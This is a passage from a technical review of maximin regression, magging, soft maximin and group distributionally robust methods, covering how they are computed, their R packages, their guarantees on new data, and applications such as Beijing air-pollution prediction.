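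Their own method defines subpopulations by the predictors and averages out the noise at each predictor value. Unlike maximin prediction, its basic form assumes that the relation between predictors and outcome is the same for everyone. When the predictors have the same distribution in both groups, as in the example, no subpopulation defined by the predictors can separate group 2 from group 1. The pooled coefficients (1.75, 0.5) then give the lowest expected loss at every predictor value, so the method returns the pooled model. An extension allows for unmeasured variables that alter the relation, but the user must specify how strongly those variables could affect it.

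For data ordered in time, Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, look for the part of the relation that stays constant. They estimate the coefficients and the predictors' covariances in many time windows, then search for combinations of predictors that are uncorrelated with the remaining combinations in every window and whose coefficients don't change. They fit this constant part to the whole record and, if recent outcomes are available, estimate the changing part from those.

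They tested the method in a laboratory light tunnel, where a sensor measured light from three sources. The effect of the strongest source depended on the angle between two polarizers, which the models did not receive. After 7,000 observations for training, the angle moved outside its earlier range for the last 1,000. The table shows the explained variance as a fraction of the outcome's variance:

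| Model | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.56 | −10.7 |
| Maximin (by magging) | 0.48 | −2.19 |
| Constant part only | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The maximin model lost much less than the pooled model but still did far worse than predicting the average. No division of the training data could have produced a group with the new angle, because no training observation had that angle. The constant part avoided the loss but explained almost nothing. Lazzaretto and colleagues note that their method is sensitive to noise and needs a long record to separate the constant part from the rest.

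## Computing the model on large data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann state that "under certain circumstances" the maximin estimator can be orders of magnitude faster to compute than standard penalized regression. In their experiments, most of the speed came from a shortcut that pooled regression could also use. Such an advantage would be surprising, because the maximin criterion needs information about every group separately, whereas pooled least squares needs only totals over all the data.

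### Solving the problem directly

The direct estimator chooses the β that minimizes

(largest value of −V_g(β) over the groups) + λ × (size of β).

Here V_g(β) is the explained variance of β in the sample from group g, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the size of β, which is the sum of the absolute coefficients in the lasso version and the length of the vector in the ridge version. The problem is convex, so a method that keeps improving the solution can't end at a false optimum unless it restricts the directions in which it may move. But the function is harder to optimize because it has a kink wherever the worst group changes.

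Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time and works very well for the ordinary lasso. Lund and colleagues point out that it can fail here, as the two-group example shows. The vector (1.8, −0.9) explains a variance of 1.35 in both groups, while the maximin model explains 1.8. Improving on that vector requires changing both coefficients together, because any small change to one alone lowers the explained variance in one of the groups. Coordinate descent would therefore stop at (1.8, −0.9).

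Meinshausen and Bühlmann's second suggestion replaces the smallest explained variance with the smooth expression

(V_1^ζ + … + V_G^ζ)^(1/ζ).

Maximizing this expression leads to weighted least squares, where each observation in group g has a weight proportional to V_g^(ζ−1). If ζ is close to zero, a group with half the explained variance of another gets about twice the weight. The weights depend on the fit, so the analyst starts with equal weights, fits the model, recomputes the weights and refits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that a few rounds are typically enough, but each round is a full regression, and they acknowledge that this method is generally slower than a pooled fit.

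Lund and colleagues found that the approximation did not work in practice. One likely reason is that the published formula lets ζ go to zero, while the expression approaches the smallest explained variance only when ζ goes to minus infinity. When ζ is just above zero, maximizing the expression is almost the same as maximizing the product of the explained variances. With ζ = 0.01, the best vector in the two-group example is about (1.34, −0.32), and its explained variance is 2.81 in group 1 and 1.43 in group 2.

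This affects the exchange-rate study, where Meinshausen and Bühlmann used ζ = 0.01. If they applied the formula as printed, their model nearly maximized the product of the explained variances in the three blocks, not the smallest of them. Such a model still favours weak blocks much more than pooled least squares does, but its steady performance would be evidence for a compromise between pooled least squares and maximin.

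The alternation can also fail to settle. In the two-group example with ζ = 0.01 and equal weights for the groups at the start, it gives:

| Round | Weight of group 1 | Explained variance: group 1 | Explained variance: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 3.97 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4.34 | −0.02 |

Each correction overshoots by more than the last. After the fourth round, the formula would have to raise a negative number to a fractional power, so the procedure breaks down. If it started from the pooled model, it would break down at once, because that model's explained variance in group 2 is −0.81. Moving only halfway to the new weights in each round stops the overshooting in this example.

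With few predictors, none of this is necessary. Standard convex optimization software can find the β and the largest number t such that V_g(β) ≥ t in every group. It needs only each group's average products, which a computer can calculate in one pass through the data. For the exchange-rate model, with 60 predictors and three blocks, that is about 11,000 numbers, however many minutes of trading the record contains.

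With many predictors, memory becomes the main constraint. Pooled regression on n observations and p predictors has to store either the data (np numbers) or the matrix of average products between predictors (p² numbers). The direct maximin estimator needs a separate matrix for each of the G groups, so it has to store either the data or Gp² numbers, whichever is smaller. With a million predictors, 3,000 observations and three groups, both methods would store the 3 billion numbers in the data, because the matrices would be larger.

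### The shortcut at the largest penalty

The problem becomes much smaller if the analyst makes the penalty as strong as possible. Above some value of λ, the estimated coefficients β are all zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann use the direction of β when λ is just below that value.

To find this direction, let c_g be the vector of average products between each predictor and the outcome in group g. The explained variance is then 2β′c_g minus the average squared prediction, which is quadratic in β. When β is a hundredth of its former size, the first term is also a hundredth of its former size, but the quadratic term is only a ten-thousandth. Near the vanishing point, the quadratic term therefore drops out, and the direction solves a simpler problem:

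minimize the size of β, subject to β′c_g ≥ 1 in every group.

The number 1 is arbitrary, since it affects only the length of the solution. The analyst afterwards chooses the length that predicts best, which means optimizing a single number. (The published formula uses sums of products where this one uses averages, which makes no difference when the groups are equally large.)

The lasso version is a linear programme and the ridge version a quadratic programme, and standard software solves both quickly. Neither needs the products between predictors, so the analyst stores only the G vectors c_g, which contain pG numbers. With a million predictors and three groups, these vectors contain 3 million numbers, a thousandth of what the full data would take up. The saving is smaller if most entries in the data are zero, as with word counts, because software can then store only the non-zero entries.

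The ridge solution has the same direction as the point in the convex hull of the vectors c_g that is closest to zero in Euclidean distance. If the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, c_g equals b_g, so the shortcut gives the exact direction of the maximin model. In the two-group example, it returns (2/3, −1/3), and multiplying this by 1.8 gives the maximin model (1.2, −0.6).

Correlated predictors cause errors, because c_g mixes each predictor's own effect with the effects of the others. Suppose there is a single group, the two predictors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the true coefficients are (1, −0.5). Then c is (0.55, 0.40), and the fit has the same direction, so its second coefficient has the wrong sign. Even when scaled to its best length, the model explains a variance of only 0.25 out of a possible 0.35. This may be acceptable for a quick prediction, but the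 coefficients are misleading.

The lasso version is sparse. A linear programme with G constraints of this kind always has a solution with at most G non-zero coefficients, so with three groups the model needs at most three predictors, even if four million are available. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend the shortcut for a fast first look or for very noisy data, where a strong penalty is sensible anyway. They expect a tuned penalty to predict at least as well as the shortcut.

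### The company reports

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the shortcut on annual reports that thousands of listed US companies filed between 1996 and 2000. The predictors were the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases. The outcome was the volatility of the company's share price in the 12 months after the report, measured against its volatility before the report. They trained on 3,000 reports and tested on just over 16,000 others. They used between 1,000 and 4,272,227 predictors, taken in the order they appear in the data set.

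They compared the shortcut with pooled lasso and ridge regressions from glmnet, a widely used package that updates one coefficient at a time. They chose the penalty for the pooled regressions by cross-validation. The maximin fits had no penalty to choose and used either three groups or a number selected by cross-validation.

To measure accuracy, they drew random sets of 500 reports, standardized the outcomes and predictions, and summed their products. They present the results only as histograms. For the lasso, the pooled and maximin models had similar average accuracy, but the pooled model's accuracy varied more from set to set and fell more from training to test data. With 10,000 predictors or fewer, the pooled lasso selected no predictors, while the maximin lasso still found a weak signal. For ridge regression, accuracy fell much more from training to test data for the pooled model than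 for the maximin model. The pooled model was also slightly more likely to have very low or negative explained variance in a set of 500.

These results provide little evidence about protection against a bad period, because random sets of 500 reports all contain nearly the same mixture of years. Consecutive blocks of test reports would have tested this better, and the reports were already in date order.

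The maximin ridge fit was more than ten times faster than the pooled ridge fit when the number of groups was chosen by cross-validation, and about a thousand times faster with three fixed groups. The maximin fits also slowed down less as the number of observations grew. For the lasso, the maximin fit with a cross-validated number of groups was faster than the pooled fit at every number of predictors tested.

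The pooled and maximin fits differed in more than the criterion. The pooled models kept the quadratic term and required a search for a penalty. With glmnet's default settings, cross-validation fits a model at each of up to 100 penalties on ten partial data sets and again on the full data, for a total of up to 1,100 fits. The maximin model with three fixed groups omitted the quadratic term and needed only one fit.

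Pooled regression can take the same shortcut. With a single group, the ridge version becomes marginal regression, in which each coefficient is proportional to the average product of its predictor with the outcome. Computing these products takes np multiplications, whether the analyst sums them over all the data or within each of three groups. The maximin model then also requires solving a quadratic programme with three constraints, which takes almost no time. Pooled marginal regression should therefore be at least as fast, and the thousandfold gain must come almost entirely from dropping the quadratic term and the penalty search.

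The pooled ridge regression could also have been faster without the shortcut. When there are far more predictors than observations, ridge regression can work from the products between pairs of observations. For 3,000 reports, there are only 9 million of these products, and after computing them once, the analyst can try many penalties with little extra computation. The comparison was therefore partly between a specialized method and a general-purpose package.

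The same doubt applies to accuracy, because a very strong penalty usually narrows the gap between training and test results, whatever the criterion. The study doesn't include pooled marginal regression, so it can't show whether the maximin criterion or the strong penalty made the models more stable.

### Fitting the groups separately

Magging, short for maximin aggregation, avoids the joint problem by using the fact that the maximin model is a weighted average of the group coefficients. Bühlmann and Meinshausen compute it as follows:

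1. Fit a model to each group by any suitable method, which gives the estimated vectors b_1, …, b_G.
2. For every pair of groups g and h, compute H_gh = b_g′Σb_h, the average product of the two models' predictions over all the observations.
3. Find the weights w that minimize w′Hw, subject to the weights being non-negative and summing to one.
4. Return w_1b_1 + … + w_Gb_G.

In the two-group example, the entries of H are 2² + 1² = 5 and 1² + (−1)² = 2 on the diagonal, and 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 elsewhere, so

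H = [[5, 1], [1, 2]].

If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has 1 − w, then w′Hw is 5w² + 2w(1 − w) + 2(1 − w)² = 5w² − 2w + 2. This is smallest at w = 0.2, where it equals 1.8. These are the weight and the guarantee found earlier, so magging returns the maximin model (1.2, −0.6).

Step 3 is a quadratic programme with G unknowns, however many predictors there are, and Bühlmann and Meinshausen give a few lines of R code for it. If H is singular, as it always is when there are more groups than predictors, they add a small number to its diagonal. Steps 2 to 4 don't use the outcome, so magging doesn't need the leave-out predictions that stacking uses.

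The fits in step 1 can run on separate machines, each of which sends back only its coefficients. Bühlmann and Meinshausen also argue that splitting the data can reduce the total computation. If fitting n observations takes time proportional to n^α, then fitting G groups of n/G observations divides the total time by G^(α−1). With α = 2 and ten groups, the total time falls by a factor of 10, and running the fits in parallel on ten machines reduces the wait by a factor of 100.

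For ordinary least squares, however, α is about 1. Most of the computation goes into forming the products between predictors, which takes about np² multiplications however the analyst divides the observations. Solving for the coefficients takes about p³ more, and magging repeats this step in every group. Pooled least squares can also use many machines, because each can compute the products for its own share of the data and a central machine can add them. Magging takes less computation than mixture models, and often less than the direct maximin estimator, but for linear models it doesn't take less than pooling.

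Dividing the data into smaller groups also reduces accuracy. The corrected limit on magging's squared distance from the maximin model includes a term that grows with the square root of η1, the largest squared error of any group's fit. For lasso fits, Bühlmann and Meinshausen give η1 as of order κ√(log(pG)/m), where m is the size of the smallest group. The corrected limit then shrinks only in proportion to 1/m^(1/4), although stronger assumptions give faster rates. Having 100 machines is therefore not enough reason to split the data into 100 groups.

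Bühlmann and Meinshausen demonstrate magging on 50 simulated recordings of one signal, a mixture of two frequencies. Each recording also contains noise and seven other frequencies, chosen at random from 100, with random timing. They fit all 100 frequencies to every recording and combine the fits. The equal average, which is the same as the pooled fit here, looks little like the signal. Magging and the direct estimator both recover it quite well.

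Averaging fails because each unwanted frequency occurs in only three or four recordings on average, too few for its random timings to cancel. Magging can give less weight to recordings with strong unwanted components, and can balance components that point in opposite directions. No choice of weights can remove the signal, because it is the same in every recording and the weights sum to one. The demonstration suits the method because the recordings share both this signal and their time points, which makes Σ the same in every group. When Σ differs between groups, magging can miss the model that maximizes the smallest explained variance, even if the fit in each group is perfect.

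### A smooth version for images and other arrays

Soft maximin still solves the joint problem, but it replaces the exact minimum with a smooth function to maximize, the soft minimum −(1/ζ) log Σ_g exp(−ζV_g). At each step, Lund and colleagues compute, for each group, the direction that would improve its fit, then average these directions with weights proportional to exp(−ζV_g). At the pooled model in the two-group example, with ζ = 1, group 2 gets 99.6% of the weight. These weights are still defined when an explained variance is negative, unlike those in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's approximation.

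After each step, the algorithm moves the coefficients towards zero to account for the lasso penalty. If the result does not improve enough on the worst of the last few results, the algorithm shortens the step and tries again. Lund and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if at least one group has enough data to determine all its coefficients.

The soft minimum is between 0 and log(G)/ζ below the true minimum. The soft maximin model's guarantee is therefore at most log(G)/ζ below the best possible one. In the two-group example with ζ = 1, this limit is 0.69 and the actual shortfall is 0.22. For 275 groups, the limit is 2.8 with ζ = 2 and 0.06 with ζ = 100.

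A large ζ makes the function bend more sharply, so the steps need to be shorter. The 2019 text of the paper omits a factor of ζ from its formula for this curvature. The fixed step size it derives for groups with identical predictors may therefore be too large when ζ is large. The version that checks every step doesn't use the formula.

The main computational gain comes from the structure of the data. Each recording of a ferret's brain had 25 × 25 pixels at 977 time points, and the model had 19,600 coefficients, so a full table of predictors for one recording would contain about 12 billion numbers. Because each predictor is a product of three functions, one for each direction in the image and one for time, the software stores only the values of these functions, about 192,000 numbers, and computes with them directly.

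On a laptop, ten soft maximin fits to the raw ferret recordings, one for each penalty, took about 60 seconds, while a single magging fit took 100. For the preprocessed recordings, each method took about 110 seconds. In a three-dimensional simulation with 50 groups, soft maximin took about 30 seconds and magging about 140, and soft maximin's mean squared error was about a fifth of magging's. Magging spent most of its time on the separate group fits, which several machines could have shared, so magging might be faster than soft maximin on a cluster. *Soft Maximin Estimation for Heterogeneous Data*, the published version, reports in its abstract that soft maximin can improve on both pooled least squares and strict maximin in prediction and computation.

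Two R packages implement these methods. SMME (Lund, 2023) provides soft maximin with the lasso or with SCAD, a penalty that shrinks large coefficients less. FRESHD, which Lund (2022) describes as particularly efficient for array data, includes magging. It also solves the lasso version of the direct maximin problem without smoothing, but only if all groups share the same predictor values (R Documentation, *Maximin signal estimation*). Recordings on a common grid meet this condition, but data from hospitals with different patients do not.

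Neither package is now easy to install. CRAN (2025), the main public repository for R packages, archived FRESHD on 22 December 2025 because it depends on another archived package. Three days later, CRAN archived SMME because nobody had fixed its reported problems in time. Old versions of both remain available. An analyst who needs only magging can implement it in a few lines of code.

### Many groups and the largest error

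Kinks also make the worst-case error model difficult to compute. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Naren Sarayu Manoj and Kumar Kshitij Patel, July 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of groups. The next table compares it with older methods. In the table, r is the number of linearly independent predictors. For the last two methods, ε is the permitted relative excess in the largest root mean squared error, and for the first two it is an absolute excess. The counts leave out constants and most logarithms.

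| Method | Number of steps | Work in each step |
|---|---|---|
| Subgradient descent | 1/ε², times a factor that depends on the data's scale | one gradient |
| Accelerated gradient descent on a smoothed loss | 1/ε, times a similar factor | one gradient |
| Interior point | √G × log(1/ε) | one linear system |
| Block Lewis weights | (smaller of r and G)^(1/3) / ε^(2/3) | one linear system |

Each step of a gradient method takes little computation, but these methods can need very many steps when some combinations of predictors vary much more than others. Interior-point methods approach the solution from inside the permitted region and need few steps even for high accuracy. However, the upper bound on their number of steps grows with the number of groups. Copying every group 100 times raises this bound tenfold, even though the solution doesn't change.

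Block Lewis weights are weights on the observations that let a weighted least-squares problem approximate the worst-case problem. The quality of the approximation depends on the number of predictors but not on the number of groups. The algorithm uses the weights to choose a starting point and to shape a small region around the current model. Within that region, it minimizes a smoothed version of the largest error, then moves to the solution and repeats. With ten predictors, 10,000 groups and ε = 0.01, the formulas in the table give about 46 steps, compared with 460 for an interior-point method.

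These counts are a poor guide to running time. The full guarantee includes a logarithm raised to the power 14/3, and this factor exceeds 300,000 for a data set the size of the one in Manoj and Patel's main test. The task in that test is to predict income from ten variables for 200 people in each of 51 US regions. Their method came within 1% of the lowest possible worst-case error in 0.019 seconds. An interior-point method took 0.066 seconds and the best gradient method took 0.062, while subgradient descent never came within 1%.

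The test gives little evidence that the Lewis weights help. A simpler version, which uses a round region and no Lewis weights, also took 0.019 seconds. Both versions omitted the acceleration that the theoretical guarantee depends on. On simulated data with 100 groups, five of them extreme, the weights helped very slightly, and the interior-point method reached the lowest final error. With 51 groups, every method that succeeded took less than a tenth of a second, so an analyst could use any of them.

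The choice of criterion had a clearer effect than the choice of algorithm. The model with the lowest average error had a mean squared error of 108.2 on average and 138.1 in California, the worst region. The model chosen for its worst-case error lowered California's error by 24.3 and brought the errors in all regions to between about 107 and 114, but raised the average error to about 112.

Manoj and Patel also give an algorithm for the compromises described earlier, in which p = 2 gives the average error and larger values of p approach the worst case. The number of steps grows with the smaller of r and G, raised to the power (p − 2)/(3p − 2). The exponent is 0 for p = 2, 0.2 for p = 4, and close to 1/3 for very large p. For a fixed p, higher accuracy adds only logarithmic factors, so a compromise may be easier to compute than the worst-case model. There is also little reason to choose a very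 large p, because once p reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups (about 5.7 for 51 groups), the largest root mean squared error is at most twice the lowest achievable.

These algorithms minimize error, but a small change to the data lets the worst-case version compute the maximin model too. Let s_g be the mean squared outcome in group g, and let C be the largest of these values. The explained variance is s_g minus the error, so maximizing the smallest explained variance is the same as minimizing the largest value of error + (C − s_g). The analyst can add C − s_g to each group's error by giving the group one artificial observation, with all its predictors equal to zero and an outcome of the right size. In the two-group example, s_g is 6 in group 1 and 4 in group 2, so group 2 needs an extra error of 2. The worst-case error model for the altered data is (1.2, −0.6), which is the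 maximin model for the original data.

The accuracy of the result then applies to the altered error, which in the example is 6 − 1.8 = 4.2. If its square root is 1% too high, the altered error is about 2% too high, or 0.08, which is nearly 5% of the guaranteed explained variance. That is tolerable here, but not when the predictors explain very little. If a model of exchange-rate returns could explain only 0.5% of the outcome's variance, the permitted excess would be about four times the guaranteed explained variance. An interior-point method would then be better, because its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

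## Whether the guarantee holds for new data

The maximin model's guarantee is about the training groups, however precisely an analyst computes the model, but the user wants good predictions at the next hospital or in the next year. New data can differ from the training data in the group proportions, the coefficients, the noise or the predictors, and the guarantee holds up better under some of these changes than others.

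### Mixtures instead of a ball

In much of the research on distributionally robust optimisation, the set of distributions is a ball of all distributions within a chosen distance of a central one, usually that of the pooled training data. The distance may be an f-divergence, which depends on how much reweighting of the observations it takes to turn one distribution into the other, or a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the observations have to move.

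Maximin prediction, like group DRO, uses the training groups and all their mixtures instead. A mixture takes a share q_g of its observations from each group g. In the two-group example, this set covers any batch of patients from the two groups, including a batch from group 2 alone. Group 2 supplies only a quarter of the pooled data, so a ball around the pooled data would have to be large to include that batch. A ball that large would also include distributions that resemble neither group, such as one in which large noise values are much more common.

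A set of mixtures also needs no radius. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) note this advantage in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, where they learn one treatment policy from the records of several health systems. Their set contains every source, while earlier methods had to choose an average model and a distance around it. But a set of mixtures excludes any relation that isn't a mixture of the training groups' relations, however close it is to one.

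*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) combines the two ideas by drawing a Wasserstein ball around each source and protecting against the distributions that lie in all the balls. It also finds that a frequentist decision-maker, who assigns no prior probabilities, gains nothing from the source data without some information about how far the target is from the sources. So any guarantee for new data needs an assumption that connects them to the old data. Maximin prediction assumes that the new data are a mixture of the training groups.

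### The worst mixture is a single group

As noted for group DRO, a model's mean squared error on a mixture of the groups is a weighted average of its errors in each group, so it can't exceed the error in the worst group. Each group is itself a mixture, with a share of 1 for that group, so the worst case over all mixtures equals the worst case over the groups. The same argument works for explained variance, because the mean squared outcome on a mixture is also a weighted average. The argument holds even if the relation isn't linear or the predictor distribution differs between groups.

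The argument for regret needs one more step, because the best model for a mixture may differ from the best model for each group. Let R_g be the model's mean squared error in group g, and R*_g the smallest error that any permitted model achieves there. A single model for the whole mixture can't have a smaller error than the best separate models for the groups, so its error is at least Σ q_g R*_g. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most Σ q_g (R_g − R*_g), which can't exceed the largest regret in any group. Freni and colleagues proved this result, while the results for error and explained variance were already known.

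Regret can be much smaller on a mixture of groups than in each group alone. In the two-group example, the model (1.5, 0) has a regret of 1.25 in each group. On an equal mixture of the two, it is the best linear model, so its regret is zero.

### A new hospital between the old ones

A new hospital may not be a mixture of the old ones. In an equal mixture of groups 1 and 2, the second coefficient is 1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half. At a new hospital with coefficients (1.5, 0), the second coefficient is 0 for everyone. The average outcome for given predictor values is the same in both cases, but the outcomes are spread differently around that average.

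If the predictors have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee extends to any new group whose regression function is a weighted average of those in the training groups. Wang and colleagues showed this for explained variance, and Freni and colleagues extended it to regret. In the linear case, neither measure contains the noise variance. The smallest explained variance over the convex hull occurs at one of the groups, as in the proof for the maximin model. The regret (b − β)′Σ(b − β) is convex in b, so its value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values, and its largest value over the hull also occurs at one of the groups.

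For mean squared error, the result can fail unless the noise variance is the same everywhere. In the example, the model that minimizes worst-case error, (1.4, −0.2), has an error of 2.8 in both groups. Suppose a new hospital has group 1's coefficients and group 2's noise variance of 2. The model's error there is 1.8 + 2 = 3.8, although both the coefficients and the noise variance occurred in training. Its explained variance and regret at this hospital are the same as in group 1.

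A shift in the average outcome has a similar effect. If the predictors have mean zero and the new hospital's average outcome is 1 higher than the analyst assumed, the mean squared error rises by 1, while the improvement over the old constant prediction stays the same. An analyst without outcomes from the new hospital can't check the noise or the average outcome there. This is a reason to prefer explained variance or regret to plain error, even for someone who thinks noise should count as harm.

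### Coefficients beyond the hull

When the new coefficients lie outside the convex hull, the guarantee no longer holds in general, but the maximin model may still meet it. By the half-space condition, the model's explained variance is at least the guaranteed 1.8 for any new group with coefficients (x, y) where 2x − y ≥ 3, and it is positive whenever 2x − y exceeds 1.5. For example, the explained variance is 5.4 at (3, 0), which lies outside the hull, and −0.6 at (0.5, 0). Roughly, the model remains reliable when the new group's relations are stronger but of the same kind, but not when they are much weaker or reversed.

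The regret model's guarantee covers a region that is limited in every direction. In the example, its regret is at most 1.25 for coefficient vectors within a distance of 1.12 from (1.5, 0). This circle includes (0.5, 0). At (3, 0), which is outside the circle, the regret is 2.25.

With G training groups and p predictors, the probability that the model performs worse on a new group than the guarantee allows is at most (p + 1)/(G + 1). This assumes that the training groups and the new one are random draws from the same population, and that the analyst knows the relation in each training group exactly. Under any of the three criteria, at most p + 1 groups determine the solution, and removing the others doesn't change it. The model can perform worse than guaranteed on the new group only if that group would be one of the determining groups if the model were fitted to all G + 1. The new group is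 no more likely than the others to be one of them, which gives the bound.

With two predictors and 100 groups, this limit is about 3%. With the 60 predictors and three blocks of the exchange-rate study, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The limit depends on the number of predictors and groups, so having many observations in each group doesn't lower it.

Future periods are also rarely random draws from the past. If a slope has drifted from 2 down to 1, next year's slope may well be 0.9, which is outside the hull. The maximin slope of 1 would then explain 0.8 times the predictor's variance instead of the guaranteed 1. If the true slope falls below 0.5, the explained variance turns negative. The maximin model's failure in the light-tunnel experiment came from a larger change of this kind.

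Widening the set of coefficients before fitting the model extends the guarantee to more new groups. Xu and colleagues let the mixture weights differ from one feature to another, so their set includes combinations that match no mixture of whole sources. In the two-group example, the first coefficient could then take any value from 1 to 2 and the second any value from −1 to 1, independently of each other. The point in this set closest to zero is (1, 0), which guarantees an explained variance of 1 instead of 1.8. The wider guarantee also covers a hospital with coefficients (1, 1), where the original maximin model has an explained variance of −0.6.

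### When the predictors change

The guarantee can fail if the predictors change, even when the coefficients match those of a training group. Suppose the second predictor has a variance of 4 instead of 1 at a new hospital whose patients follow group 1's relation. The maximin model (1.2, −0.6) has the wrong sign for this predictor, whose contribution to the explained variance is now four times as large. The model's explained variance therefore falls from 1.8 to −2.88.

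Guo deals with this by using unlabelled data from the target, meaning records of the predictors without outcomes. A new hospital can often supply these before it has recorded any outcomes. Guo fixes the predictor distribution at the target's and lets the relation between predictors and outcome be any mixture of those in the training groups. The solution is again the point of the convex hull closest to zero, but distance is now measured using the target's second-moment matrix, Σ_Q, instead of Σ.

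In the example, Σ_Q has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The products needed for the two-group formula are

b1′Σ_Q b1 = 4 + 4 = 8, b2′Σ_Q b2 = 1 + 4 = 5, b1′Σ_Q b2 = 2 − 4 = −2.

Group 1's weight is (5 + 2)/(8 + 5 + 4) = 7/17 and group 2's is 10/17, so the model is (1.41, −0.18). The table compares it with the original maximin model at the new hospital:

| Model | Coefficients | Explained variance if patients follow group 1 | If they follow group 2 |
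|---|---|---|---|
| Original maximin | (1.2, −0.6) | −2.88 | 4.32 |
| Maximin with the target's matrix | (1.41, −0.18) | 2.12 | 2.12 |

When the second predictor's variance at the target, v, is at least 0.5, its coefficient is −3/(1 + 4v). The coefficient approaches zero as v grows, because a wrong sign then increases the prediction error more.

The method gives a different model for each target, though only the weights change and the group fits stay the same. It can't help an analyst who has to publish a single model before knowing where people will use it. It also assumes that the relation within each group is linear, since replacing Σ doesn't correct for a curve. Guo notes that the analyst can capture a curve by including transformed predictors, such as squares.

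Group DRO, by contrast, mixes whole groups, including their predictor distributions, so it doesn't protect against a target whose predictor distribution differs from that of every such mixture. If the predictors have the same distribution in every group and in the target, Guo's set of possible distributions is the same as group DRO's.

### Why averaging the group fits can fail

When the predictors differ between training groups and the analyst has no sample from the target, the mixture theorem still holds. But the best model may no longer be a weighted average of the group models, so magging can fail to find it.

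Freni and colleagues prove this with an example that has three groups and one predictor between −4 and 4. The true slopes are 3, −3 and 2, and the noise variance is 1. In the first and third groups, 90% of the predictor values are positive, and in the second, 90% are negative. Any weighted average of the three models is a straight line through zero. The best such line is flat, and its largest mean squared error across the groups is 49. A V-shaped function with slopes of −2.4 on the left and 2.4 on the right has a largest error of 18.28, because it fits the first two groups well where each has most of its data.

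Magging can also fail for linear models without an intercept, but this example doesn't show it. The average squared predictor is 16/3 in all three groups, so the flat line is the best of all straight lines through zero, not just of those that are averages of the group models. A small change to the two-group example does show it. Suppose the first predictor has a variance of 4 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 2, and the second predictor has the reverse. The best weighted average of (2, 1) and (1, −1) has a largest regret of 2.07. The model (2, −1), which takes each coefficient from the group where that predictor varies most, isn't a weighted average of the two, and its regrets are only 1 and 0.25.

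An analyst with such data can still solve the joint problem directly, using each group's own second-moment matrix. Guo's method avoids the difficulty by evaluating all the group models on the same target predictors.

### Any prediction method

Wang and colleagues extend Guo's approach from linear models to any type of prediction model, such as random forests, boosted trees or neural networks. The weights are calculated as in magging, except that the predictions are averaged over the target's predictors. The theorem requires the permitted models to include every group's true regression function and all weighted averages of these functions.

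Errors in the fitted models also distort the average products of their predictions, and therefore the weights. To reduce this distortion, Wang and colleagues fit each group's model on half of its data, then use the other half to estimate and correct for how much the model's errors change each product. If the predictors differ between places, they give more weight to observations that are common at the target. In simulations with three groups, the correction made both the weights and the final model more accurate.

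They also compare the three criteria in this setting, and here maximin has a computational advantage. When the user restricts the mixture weights to an arbitrary convex set, the maximin and worst-case error models remain easy to compute, but the regret problem becomes NP-hard. (Their printed two-group formula for worst-case error lacks a factor of 2 in the denominator. In the two-group example it would give group 1 a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.4, which raises the largest error from 2.8 to 3.45.)

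Wang and colleagues also object to regret because they think a less certain guess, and so a larger restricted set, should change the model. Suppose the user expects an equal mixture in the two-group example and allows group 1's share to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Widening the range to 0.3 to 0.7 leaves the regret model at (1.5, 0) but moves the maximin model from (1.4, −0.2) to (1.3, −0.4). If errors on either side of the guess are equally bad, though, keeping the model for the middle of the range is reasonable, so this objection is weaker than the computational one.

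The main application predicts fine-particle air pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing from weather data. Models were trained on five monitoring sites and tested on seven others, separately for each season from 2013 to 2016. Each method was scored by its smallest explained variance among the seven test sites. The proposed method scored best in every season except winter 2015, when group DRO was slightly better. Pooling all the training data usually did much worse, and giving more weight to training observations whose weather resembled the target's helped little.

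This is more direct evidence for the maximin criterion than the exchange-rate study, because it uses several new places and many seasons. But all the sites are in one city. Group DRO also used a neural network while the other methods used boosted trees, so the difference between group DRO and maximin may come from the type of model. The comparison with pooling doesn't have this problem.

A few labelled observations from the target can improve the model further. Wang and colleagues simulated a target that was a mixture of four groups, with 60% of the weight on one of them. They found the mixture that best fitted a small labelled sample from the target, then allowed only weights near it. With just 20 labelled observations, this restricted model beat the maximin model that allowed all mixtures. With 100, even a model trained on the target sample alone beat the unrestricted maximin model, though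 not the restricted one. But restricting the weights around a wrong guess can make the model worse. A tight restriction around an equal mixture did worse than no restriction.

### Classification

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use the same set of distributions for categorical outcomes, such as whether a patient is readmitted. Their loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The worst mixture is again a single group, but the solution has no closed form, and the model is no longer a simple average of the group models. An algorithm adjusts the coefficients and the mixture weights together until changing the coefficients alone cannot lower the loss and changing the weights alone cannot raise it.

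In a simulation with two groups and different predictors at the target, the first group's share of the training data ranged from 10% to 90%. The proposed method had a lower worst-case loss than both group DRO and pooling at every share. The pooled model's results depended strongly on the share, while those of the two worst-case methods were steady.

With this loss, a two-category model whose coefficients are all zero gives each category a probability of one half, and its loss is log 2 in every group. Minimizing the largest loss therefore maximizes the smallest improvement over that prediction, which is a form of maximin. If no model beats the half-and-half prediction in every group, the method returns that prediction for everyone, just as the maximin model can have all its coefficients at zero.

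*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also handles data from a single source by dividing them into parts and treating each part as a group. It cites Meinshausen and Bühlmann for this idea.

### Worst-case random forests

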